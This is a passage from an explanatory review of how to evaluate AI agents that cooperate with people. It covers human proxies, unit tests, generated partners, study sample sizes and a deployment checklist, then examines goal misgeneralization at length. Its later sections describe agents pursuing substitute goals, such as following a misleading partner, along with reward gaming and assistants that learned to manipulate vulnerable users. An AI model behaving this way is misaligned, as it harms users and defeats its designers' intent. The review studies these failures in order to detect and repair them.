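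A better proxy therefore differs from the training model in more than its sample of games. For example, it could model different players (most of the Minecraft models shared the same five) or use a different modelling method.

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built a shared test for Hanabi in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They cloned human players from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games, then trained the clones further by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the original clone. In two-player games, pairs of the original clones lost all their lives, and so scored zero, 11% to 18% of the time. After the extra training, this happened in 0.1% of games or fewer, although the further-trained clones predicted people's moves slightly less well than the originals.

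Developers get 3,079 of the recorded games for training, but not the proxies. They register in advance and get one run of 1,000 games with the proxies through an online interface. This guards against another kind of overfitting, in which a team tests many versions of its agent on the same proxy and reports only the luckiest result.

| Two-player agent | Human games used for training | Mean score | Median score |
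|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to a clone | 1,858 | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 |
| Clone | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0 |

Off-belief learning is a self-play method designed to stop agents from reading private meanings into each other's moves. Other-Play's median score is five points above its mean, which suggests that it usually does well but sometimes loses all its points. Reporting only the mean would hide this.

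This test can still miss overfitting because the proxies may share flaws with the agent's training partner. A best response to a clone of the full dataset scored 22.59 with the proxies, almost as much as the proxies score with themselves (22.76). Since the clone and the proxies learned from the same games, that score is weak evidence of how the agent would do with people. All the games also come from one website whose players follow a published set of conventions, so the test doesn't cover newcomers who have never read them. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the proxies still need testing in games with people.

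### Unit tests for rare situations

Average scores provide little information about rare events. Suppose a partner freezes at a critical moment once in 1,000 rounds. A study with 200 rounds has an 18% chance of including at least one such moment, but an agent that plays 100,000 rounds after release will encounter about 100.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) adapted a method from software engineering: unit tests, which check a program's response to specific awkward inputs. In Overcooked, they set up situations in which the right response is obvious to a person and measured how often the agent gave it within a time limit.

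| What the test varies | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| The situation | A finished soup is standing on the counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| The partner | A stubborn partner carrying a soup insists on coming through | Get out of the way |
| The partner, recognisable only from earlier play | The partner has stopped playing | Take over the partner's jobs |

The researchers wrote several versions of each situation, moving the players and objects, because details that shouldn't matter can change a learned agent's behaviour. They also watched trained agents play, and played with them in deliberately odd ways, to find more cases. The final tests cover four new kitchens.

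None of the agents trained by deep reinforcement learning scored above 65%. To check the tests, the researchers also ran a hand-built planner, which lists the jobs to be done, picks one and works out a route. It scored 86% on tests of unusual situations, 95% on tests of playing with partners and 75% on tests with partners recognisable only from earlier play. The planner has almost no memory, so an agent can evidently pass many of the tests in the last group just by doing the most useful job available. The planner's scores are also high partly because people with similar ideas of sensible play wrote both the planner and the tests.

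Knott and colleagues then tried three remedies. The first was to start training rounds from situations in recorded human games, so that the agent practised in more varied states. This raised the test scores in nearly every category, but average reward with a separate group of simulated partners stayed the same for agents trained with clones and fell for agents trained with versions of the planner. A developer looking only at average reward would have seen no reason to keep the change.

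The second remedy was to train with the planner instead of a clone, because a planner behaves sensibly even in situations absent from the recorded games. Agents trained with one planner handled unusual situations better than agents trained with one clone, but this advantage disappeared when training also started from recorded situations. The planner-trained agents did about as well or worse on the other tests, and the average reward was almost identical.

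The third remedy was a more varied set of partners. Training with 20 clones instead of one improved both the unit test scores and the average reward. Training with 20 versions of the planner made no difference or made things worse, possibly because they varied so much that the agent couldn't learn to play with them all. A mixture of ten clones and ten planners did about as well on the unit tests as 20 clones but earned a much higher average reward. Knott and colleagues think the reward was probably higher because their validation partners were also half clones and half planners, so training resembled validation.

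Unit tests also have a gap, because the researchers excluded situations in which the right move was unclear. For example, if a pot needs an onion, a soup will soon need a dish and the partner's hands are empty, either job may be sensible, depending on which one the partner takes. Conventions matter most in these situations, so an agent could pass every unit test and still collide with partners who walk around the kitchen in the opposite direction.

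### Generating the test partners

ZSC-Eval fills some of this gap by generating partners with different preferences. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, describe three steps:

1. Give each candidate partner the game's reward plus private rewards or penalties for a few events, such as picking up dishes, and train it together with a teammate that learns to respond to it.
2. Keep the partners whose teammates behave most differently. Two partners who stand still in different corners look different, but both require the agent to cook alone, so testing with both adds little.
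3. Divide the agent's score with each partner by the score of the teammate trained for that partner.

Dividing by the best possible score with each partner matters when partners differ in ability. Suppose a quick partner can reach 240 points with the right teammate and a slow one only 60. One agent scores 120 with the quick partner and 60 with the slow one, and another scores 160 and 20. Both agents average 90 points, but the first averages 75% of the best possible score with each partner and the second 50%.

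Wang and colleagues also had people play with the agents in two kitchens. For five of the agents, they compared the ranking from the test partners with the ranking from scores with people. In this table, 1 means the two rankings match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Cloned human proxy | 0.90 | 0.60 |
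| Other self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

This evidence is promising but limited. Every method ranked the plain self-play agent last, so the comparison depends on the order of the other four. Four agents can finish in 24 orders, so a random ranking would match perfectly about 4% of the time. ZSC-Eval may also slightly favour hidden-utility self-play, which builds its training partners in much the same way as ZSC-Eval builds its evaluation partners.

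Agents did worse, relative to what was possible, with expert partners than with moderate ones, so a test with weak partners alone will overstate how well they cooperate. The methods scored nearly the same on Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, so a good score on either layout is weak evidence. The main ZSC-Eval score averages only the middle half of the results, which leaves out the partners with whom the agent does worst. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread too, but it also covers only the middle half. Developers deciding whether to deploy an agent should therefore look at the bottom quarter separately.

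### Studies with people

All these tests use programs in place of people, and the programs don't get bored, test the agent's limits or change their minds about it. Knott and colleagues first tried to measure robustness with human players, but the players varied so much that a clear result would have required a huge sample.

The main design choice is whether each participant meets one agent (between subjects) or all of them (within subjects). Meeting all of them is more efficient because researchers can compare each person's scores across agents. But habits can carry over, so someone who has learned to keep out of one agent's way may do the same with the next. Wang and colleagues had 145 participants with usable data, who each played with seven agents in each of two kitchens, in random order. Random order spreads the carry-over across the agents but doesn't remove it.

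Participants also shouldn't know which agent they are paired with. In the Hanabi study with beginners and experts, Hu and colleagues gave all players, human and AI, random usernames. They also made the agents wait longer before moves they were less certain about, since a constant response time would have revealed which players were AI.

Researchers should record both scores and preferences. In Wang and colleagues' study the two broadly agreed, but participants could see the score as they played and earned a bonus for reaching 160, so some agreement was to be expected. In customer service, people's judgements often contradicted the automatic check.

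An overall average can also hide opposite results for beginners and experts, as it would have in the Hanabi study, although the groups there were small and the margins of error were large.

Because people adapt to an agent, its score also depends on when researchers measure it. Suppose two agents both reach 150 points by the fifth round, one starting from 140 and the other from 80. People have learned to work around the second agent, and everyone who meets it for the first time will have to do the same. Simmons and colleagues limit their claims to first encounters for this reason. A study that runs for several rounds should report the first round separately from the last.

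### Why 64 people per group

Suppose scores vary from person to person with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $n$ people play with each of two agents. The difference between the two average scores has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$.

The usual test counts a difference as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, chance would push the measured one below the threshold half the time. To get a significant result 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. For a true difference of half a standard deviation,

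$$0.5\,\sigma = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = 2\left(\frac{2.80}{0.5}\right)^2 \approx 63$$

Researchers also have to estimate $\sigma$ from the same data, which adds one more person, for a total of 64 per group. MRC CBU's *Sample sizes for testing differences in an unpaired t-test*, a table from a psychology research unit in Cambridge, lists the same number. Raising the chance of detection to 90% takes 85 people per group.

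If scores in a kitchen have a standard deviation of 40 points, one soup is half a standard deviation. Detecting a difference of half a soup would take about 250 people per agent, four times as many as detecting a difference of one soup. Carroll and colleagues had about 20 people per agent. With one score per person, groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations.

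Having each person play more rounds reduces the number of people needed, but only up to a point. If half the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between people, averaging five rounds per person cuts the number needed in each group from 64 to about 38. More rounds can't bring it much below 32, because they don't reduce the differences between people.

Letting everyone play with both agents reduces the number of people needed far more. Under the same assumption, about 34 people would be enough if each played one round with each agent, compared with 128 split between two groups. For a slightly smaller difference of 0.4 standard deviations, *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* (Brysbaert, 2019) gives a minimum of just over 50 people for this kind of design.

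Comparing an agent's advantage across groups of users takes many more participants. To detect an advantage that is half a standard deviation larger for beginners than for experts, researchers would need about 126 people in each of four groups, or about 500 in total, if each person meets only one agent. Few studies of cooperative agents come close to that, so their results for particular kinds of user are tentative at best.

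### A checklist, and when to stop

None of these studies sets a pass mark for deployment. The stopping rules below are a judgement based on the failures the studies found, and a team should choose its own thresholds before seeing any results.

1. **Run cross-play.** Train at least eight agents in separate runs, pair them in both seats, and add agents trained by other methods. Stop if the agent does worse with any cluster of competent partners than it would by working alone.
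2. **Try human proxies from a different source.** Use other players or another modelling method, and for a chat assistant use a simulator that it hasn't trained with. Stop if the agent's advantage over a simple baseline disappears when the proxy changes.
3. **Run unit tests.** Include partners who freeze, block the way, act at random or insist on their own plan. Stop after any repeatable failure that could injure someone or destroy their work, whatever the average score.
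4. **Generate partners with unusual preferences and different skill levels.** Stop if the agent gets little of the achievable score with a kind of partner that is likely to be common among its users.
5. **Study people, including beginners and experts.** Compare the agent with the realistic alternative, which may be working alone. Stop if the confidence interval still includes a loss too large to accept. "No significant difference" from a small study doesn't rule one out.
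6. **Compare the first round with the last, and scores with preferences.** Stop if the agent succeeds only after people have learned to keep out of its way, or if people like an agent that makes their results worse.
7. **Repeat the tests after every retraining.** A fix for one failure can create another, and a proxy or unit test that developers have used to guide training no longer counts as held out. Stop if no unused tests remain.

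## Telling lost skill, wrong expectations and a wrong goal apart

Developers who find that an agent fails with people also need to know why, because a repair for one cause can be useless or harmful for another. Suppose an agent stands at a counter holding out a plate that its human partner ignores. There are three main explanations:

- The agent may have lost its skill. This person has left dishes all over the counters, no training partner ever did that, and the agent's actions in such a kitchen are more or less accidental.
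- It may have a wrong expectation of its partner. It can carry the plate round, but it waits because its training partner always took the plate.
- It may have a substitute goal. Staying close to the partner went along with high scores in training, and the agent learned to do that instead of getting food served.

### Defining goal misgeneralization

An agent that stays competent but pursues the wrong goal shows goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character gets past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

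They define goal misgeneralization as getting a low reward in a changed environment while still acting capably and appearing to optimize some reward $R'$ other than the training reward $R$. To make this precise, they compare two explanations for a sequence of situations and actions, $\tau$. One is that an agent pursuing some reward produced it, and the other is that a fixed rule $d$, which they call a device, produced it without pursuing anything:

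$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The $\eta$ terms are prior probabilities. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. In a small maze, a policy that went to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being an agent under this method. A policy that had memorized one route and moved at random when it started elsewhere had a 7% probability.

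Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments and doesn't naturally fit games with several agents. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) describe the same failure informally in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, a summary of their paper *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). The failure occurs when the training reward was correct and the agent is still competent in the new situation, but its behaviour serves some other goal.

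A reward with a human partner counts as low only if it is below the best possible score with that person, as in the plate example. Being below the simulated score is not enough.

### The agent that followed its partner

The best-known example of goal misgeneralization with a partner comes from the game GoalCycle3D. The player moves through a landscape of hills and obstacles to visit coloured spheres in a hidden cyclic order. Entering the next correct sphere earns 1 point and entering a wrong one loses 1. The player may follow the cycle in either direction, so with five spheres a randomly guessed order is right one time in twelve.

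*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) trained an agent beside a scripted bot that knew the order in which to visit a set of spheres. The agent earned points only for its own visits, but following the bot was a reliable way to earn them. The bot came and went during each round, which gave the agent a reason to remember the route. An extra training task, predicting the bot's position, taught the agent to pay attention to the bot.

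Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it and kept losing points, although it could observe its reward. It would have done better by standing still, which is close to what an agent that Bhoopchand and colleagues trained without an expert had learned to do: it avoided the spheres altogether.

The penalties also gave the agent enough information to work out the correct order. Five spheres form ten pairs, and the correct order connects five of them. If every step the anti-expert takes is wrong, one lap covers the other five pairs, so an agent that kept track of its penalties could rule those pairs out.

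In contrast, *Goal Misgeneralization* also reports that the agent got stuck when its view of the world was flipped. This is lost skill, because a stuck agent isn't competently pursuing any goal.

The agent that followed the anti-expert was less clearly competent. Bhoopchand and colleagues found that it couldn't solve the task with no bot present, so it may never have learned to discover an order by itself. But when a bot showed the correct order for half a round and then left, the agent continued correctly, and when the bot had shown a wrong order, the agent repeated that.

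An earlier version of this work, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), includes a more revealing round, in which the bot demonstrated the correct order for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong one. The agent followed it into the wrong order, although it could remember the correct order after 900 steps when the bot left instead. This is good evidence for a substitute goal, because the agent had both the skill and the information to follow the correct order. However, the paper illustrates each of these conditions with a plot of a single round.

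An agent whose goal was points but who was certain that its partner knew the order would behave the same way. If it had even slight doubts, the penalties would soon lead it to stop trusting the partner. Suppose it starts with a 1% probability that a partner is misleading, and assumes that experts make a mistake on 2% of steps and misleading partners are always wrong. After two wrong steps, the probability that the partner is misleading is 96%. But every expert in training was nearly perfect, so being certain did not lower the agent's score. A goal of following the partner and complete certainty that the partner is right produce the same behaviour here, and both are reasons to train the agent with partners who are sometimes wrong.

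### Three tests

Each test below changes one thing about a failure and leaves the rest alone.

**Hold the state fixed and change the partner.** Save the exact situation in which the agent fails with a person, including the contents of its memory, and continue from there with its training partner. If it still fails, the situation itself is the problem. If it recovers, its behaviour depends on what the partner does next. Bhoopchand and colleagues measured this kind of dependence by comparing the agent's score with the expert present throughout, present for half the round, and absent:

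$$\text{CT} = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{solo}}}{E} + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{A_{\text{half}} - A_{\text{solo}}}{E}$$

Here $E$ is the expert's score and the $A$ terms are the agent's scores. An independent agent gets about 0. A pure follower matches the expert's score while the expert is present and scores 0 otherwise, so it gets 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. An agent that follows and remembers gets about 1.

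**Supplying the true partner model** is easiest with a planner that has an explicit model of its partner. The Overcooked planner did well with an exact model of the human proxy and got stuck with a slightly wrong one, so wrong expectations caused the failure. The AssistanceZero assistant also predicts the person's next action separately, so researchers could replace that prediction and leave everything else unchanged.

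Most agents have no separate partner model, so researchers have to retrain them with the true partner. Retraining also shows the agent new situations, so an improvement could come from recovered skill rather than corrected expectations. Researchers can separate the two effects by retraining a second agent that starts its rounds in the same new situations but keeps its old partner.

One way to detect a wrong goal is to build a situation in which the substitute goal and the intended one require different actions. The anti-expert does this, and so does a randomly placed coin. Langosco and colleagues used the same method in CoinRun to separate two possible substitute goals, reaching the end wall and moving right. They made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

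| Cause of the failure | Same situation, training partner | True partner model | Goals in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Still fails | Still fails | Achieves neither goal |
| Wrong expectation | Recovers | Recovers | Pursues the intended goal once it knows what the partner will do |
| Substitute goal | Recovers if this partner makes the two goals coincide | Still fails | Achieves the substitute |

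A failure can have more than one cause, so an agent may pass only part of a test. A developer should then repair lost skill first and run the tests again, because the behavior of an agent that can't act competently is little evidence of its goal.

### How much of the Overcooked gap was lost skill

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler et al., 2025) tried to measure how much of the gap between self-play and cross-play comes from unfamiliar situations. It illustrates the problem with a variant of the cat-and-dog game in which Alice presses one of several buttons, each of which can light either of two bulbs. Whichever button she presses, the lit bulb's number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so the players don't need a convention. After self-play, Bob still failed with new partners because he had learned only about the bulbs his own Alice lit. An agent trained with an Alice who pressed buttons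 at random got a perfect score with every partner.

For Overcooked, the researchers trained ten agents by self-play. At intervals they paired the agents with one another, saved every tenth situation from those games, and started later self-play rounds from the saved situations. The agents never trained with each other, so they had little chance to develop shared conventions, but they did practise in situations that other agents create.

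| Kitchen | Gap after ordinary self-play | Gap with saved starting situations | Share of gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 2 | 4 | – |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0 | 1 | – |
| Coordination Ring | 118 | 71 | 40% |
| Forced Coordination | 61 | 8 | 87% |
| Counter Circuit | 104 | 44 | 58% |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that the gap comes largely from poor coverage of situations, and that the original game is therefore unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. This explanation fits Forced Coordination. In Coordination Ring, however, more than half the gap (about three and a half soups) remains, and the researchers suggest that the original failures there came from having two equally good strategies. All ten agents also drew their starting situations from the same collection, which may have given them similar habits and made the gap look smaller than it would be with an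 unfamiliar partner.

The gap was measured in cross-play between ten self-play agents, so it misses failures that occur only in situations people create. In Cramped Room, where the gap was almost zero, the researchers played with the agents published by Carroll and colleagues, including those trained with a human model. When the researchers put plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion, although they were still able to make soup.

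In the new layouts, practice in more situations often isn't enough. In one layout, only one cook can see which recipe the kitchen needs, and can take a score penalty to press a button that shows it to the other. Self-play agents instead signalled the recipe by placing ingredients on a counter, which new partners didn't understand. The agents averaged 154 points with themselves and −55 with others. Starting training episodes from saved situations raised the cross-play score only to −17. In a layout where one cook can infer the recipe from the ingredients the other puts in the pot, the same method reduced the gap between self-play and cross-play scores from 138 to 54. It hardly changed the gap in a larger version of that layout.

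### Three failures, examined again

In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents waited at the top pot while the person filled the bottom one. They may have expected their partner to serve the soup in the top pot, as a copy of themselves would have done, or they may have been poor at using the second pot. Gessler and colleagues changed the network and trained agents in versions of the original kitchens that restricted their view, and these agents used both pots well after self-play alone. But the agent that Carroll and colleagues trained with a human model also used both pots, so changing the training partner can lead to the same improvement.

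Carroll and colleagues described this behaviour but did not run two simple tests that could help explain it. The first is to restart from the moment when the agent is waiting and return its training partner, a copy of itself. If the copy serves the soup and work resumes, the agent had a wrong expectation. The second is to block the top pot. If the agent then ignores the bottom pot, it has never learned to use it, whatever it expects of its partner.

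The agent that will not give way in Coordination Ring seems more likely to have wrong expectations, because self-play taught it that its partner goes round in the same direction. The 71 points that remain after wider practice fit this explanation. The unit tests with stubborn partners show whether an agent gets out of the way, but they do not distinguish an agent that cannot move aside from one that expects its partner to move.

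Refusing to give way can also earn the highest score. If a person steps aside after four time steps and a detour would delay the agent by six, an agent with a perfect model of people will refuse to give way every time. Carroll and colleagues did see people learn to keep clear. Such an agent has the skill, the correct expectation and the goal its reward taught it. The fault is in the reward, which is based on soups and ignores the trouble the agent causes the person. Researchers could test for this by placing the agent where stepping aside would not lower its score. If it still blocks the way, it may have learned to keep moving clockwise as a goal in itself.

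The assistant trained with role-playing users did no better with people than the assistant it started from, despite scoring much higher with its simulator. It probably has not lost skill at writing single replies, because it did slightly better at them than the starting assistant on WildBench. It may expect users to volunteer details, as role-players do. This could be tested easily by telling it in the prompt that the user mentions details only when asked, and seeing whether it starts asking. Suh and colleagues changed the simulators but not what the assistants were told about their users.

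The model may also have learned a substitute goal, since pleasing the judges and helping the user usually went together in training. The AI Alignment Forum post *more examples of goal misgeneralization* suggests a test for chat models that answer when they should have declined. If the raters would have preferred a polite refusal, the failure is goal misgeneralization. Otherwise it is specification gaming, or exploiting a flaw in the reward.

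This question is hypothetical with human raters, but it can be answered with model judges. Participants in Suh and colleagues' study chose between two replies at every turn, so the judges could score both. If the judges score the rejected replies higher, the reward was flawed. The reward was also flawed for the assistants that learned to manipulate vulnerable users, because their manipulative replies earned the approval that training rewarded. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that an assistant can have both problems, because a flawed reward can teach it a goal that also generalizes badly.

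Shah and colleagues showed the language model Gopher ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before solving an expression. When an expression had no unknowns, Gopher still asked a question, such as "What's 6?" An assistant trained with simulated users who always answer could learn the same habit, and testing it on requests that need no clarification would reveal the habit.

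### Does a wrong human model count as a correct specification?

Goal misgeneralization requires a correct training reward, but it isn't clear whether that condition holds when the simulated partner is wrong.

One view is that the agent that offers plates to people has misgeneralized its goal. The reward counted soups, which is what the designers wanted. The partner is part of the training environment, like the position of the coin in CoinRun, and Langosco and colleagues include changes in how the environment responds among the shifts they study. They also point out that an agent with a flawed reward does something unwanted that still scores highly, whereas one that misgeneralizes scores poorly on the reward it trained with. The agent that offers plates fits the second description, since it earns less than it would by carrying them.

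The opposing view is that designers specify a whole game, including the partner. In the plate example, training rewarded a handover more than carrying the plate, so it taught the agent the wrong choice. In CoinRun, running to the coin and running to the end earned the same reward, so training didn't determine which was the goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* distinguishes incorrect feedback from feedback that leaves the goal underspecified, and training with the wrong partner can produce incorrect feedback.

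The case is even stronger in an assistance game, where the assistant uses its human model to infer the goal from a person's actions. The assistant that was 95% sure of house A after two red bricks had applied its model correctly, so generalizing better would not have helped.

Asking how the desired behaviour would have scored during training separates specification errors from goal misgeneralization. Without this test, a defender of the first view could object that nearly all failures after training would count as specification errors, because every simulation is wrong somewhere. In CoinRun, running to the coin would have scored just as well as running to the end, so the failure is goal misgeneralization. Carrying the plate would have scored worse, so the plate failure comes from a wrong specification of the partner, even though the reward was right. The test is more useful than settling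 the terminology because it indicates whether the training game needs more variety or a correction.

Self-play is harder to classify because the partner changes with the agent. At first, both directions around the ring scored the same, but once the agent's copy had settled on clockwise, going the other way scored worse. The reward itself favored neither direction, so the preference for clockwise came from the training partner.

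### Matching the repair to the cause

The remedy for lost skill is practice in more situations, such as generated kitchens or starting positions taken from games between different agents or from recordings of people. None of these requires an accurate human model.

If an agent has wrong expectations about its human partner, researchers can correct the human model with recordings of people working with the current agent, or train the agent with partners that differ enough that it has to watch and adjust. A wider range of starting situations won't correct the expectations if the simulated partner is the same in all of them.

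An agent that has learned a substitute goal needs training situations in which pursuing that goal fails. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomness helped further. Bhoopchand and colleagues propose training their agent with noisy experts and experts whose goals differ from its own, so that it learns whom to copy, but they did not test this.

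The training method may have kept the agent dependent on the expert. It made the game harder as the agent improved, to keep the agent's measured dependence between 0.75 and 0.85. In a simpler game of fixed difficulty, the agent first learned to follow the expert, then to remember the order, and finally to find the order by experiment.

An agent trained on average scores can learn to ignore rare conflicts. Suppose following an expert earns 10 points a round, following a misleading partner loses 10, and checking the order first earns 9 with either. If 1% of partners mislead, following averages 9.8 points and beats checking. Checking becomes the better choice only when more than 5% of partners mislead.

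An agent that instead minimizes its largest regret, the gap between its score and that of the best choice, checks with an expert however rare misleading partners are. Following a misleading partner scores 19 points less than the best choice, while checking scores only 1 less. Similarly, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximizes the average score, but not when it approximately minimizes the largest expected regret. In its grid-world experiments, which did not involve human partners, existing regret-based methods resisted goal misgeneralization better than ordinary random variation, but did not always find the ideal policy.

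When an agent has learned the wrong goal, restoring its skill can make it do more damage. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with learned models of how the world responds and what is rewarding. Improving its model of the world makes it more competent, but if its reward model is biased, it pursues the wrong thing more effectively. For example, an agent whose goal is to stay near its partner would get in the way more reliably if it could better predict the person's route.

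Developers also can't yet predict an agent's goal from how it was trained. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents from over 100 training pipelines in more than 250 unfamiliar environments each, and notes that researchers know little about how successive training stages shape an agent's final behaviour. Agents built to work with people often go through such stages. Carroll and colleagues, for example, began with self-play and gradually introduced a human model. The conflict tests therefore need repeating after each stage, including stages meant only to improve skill.
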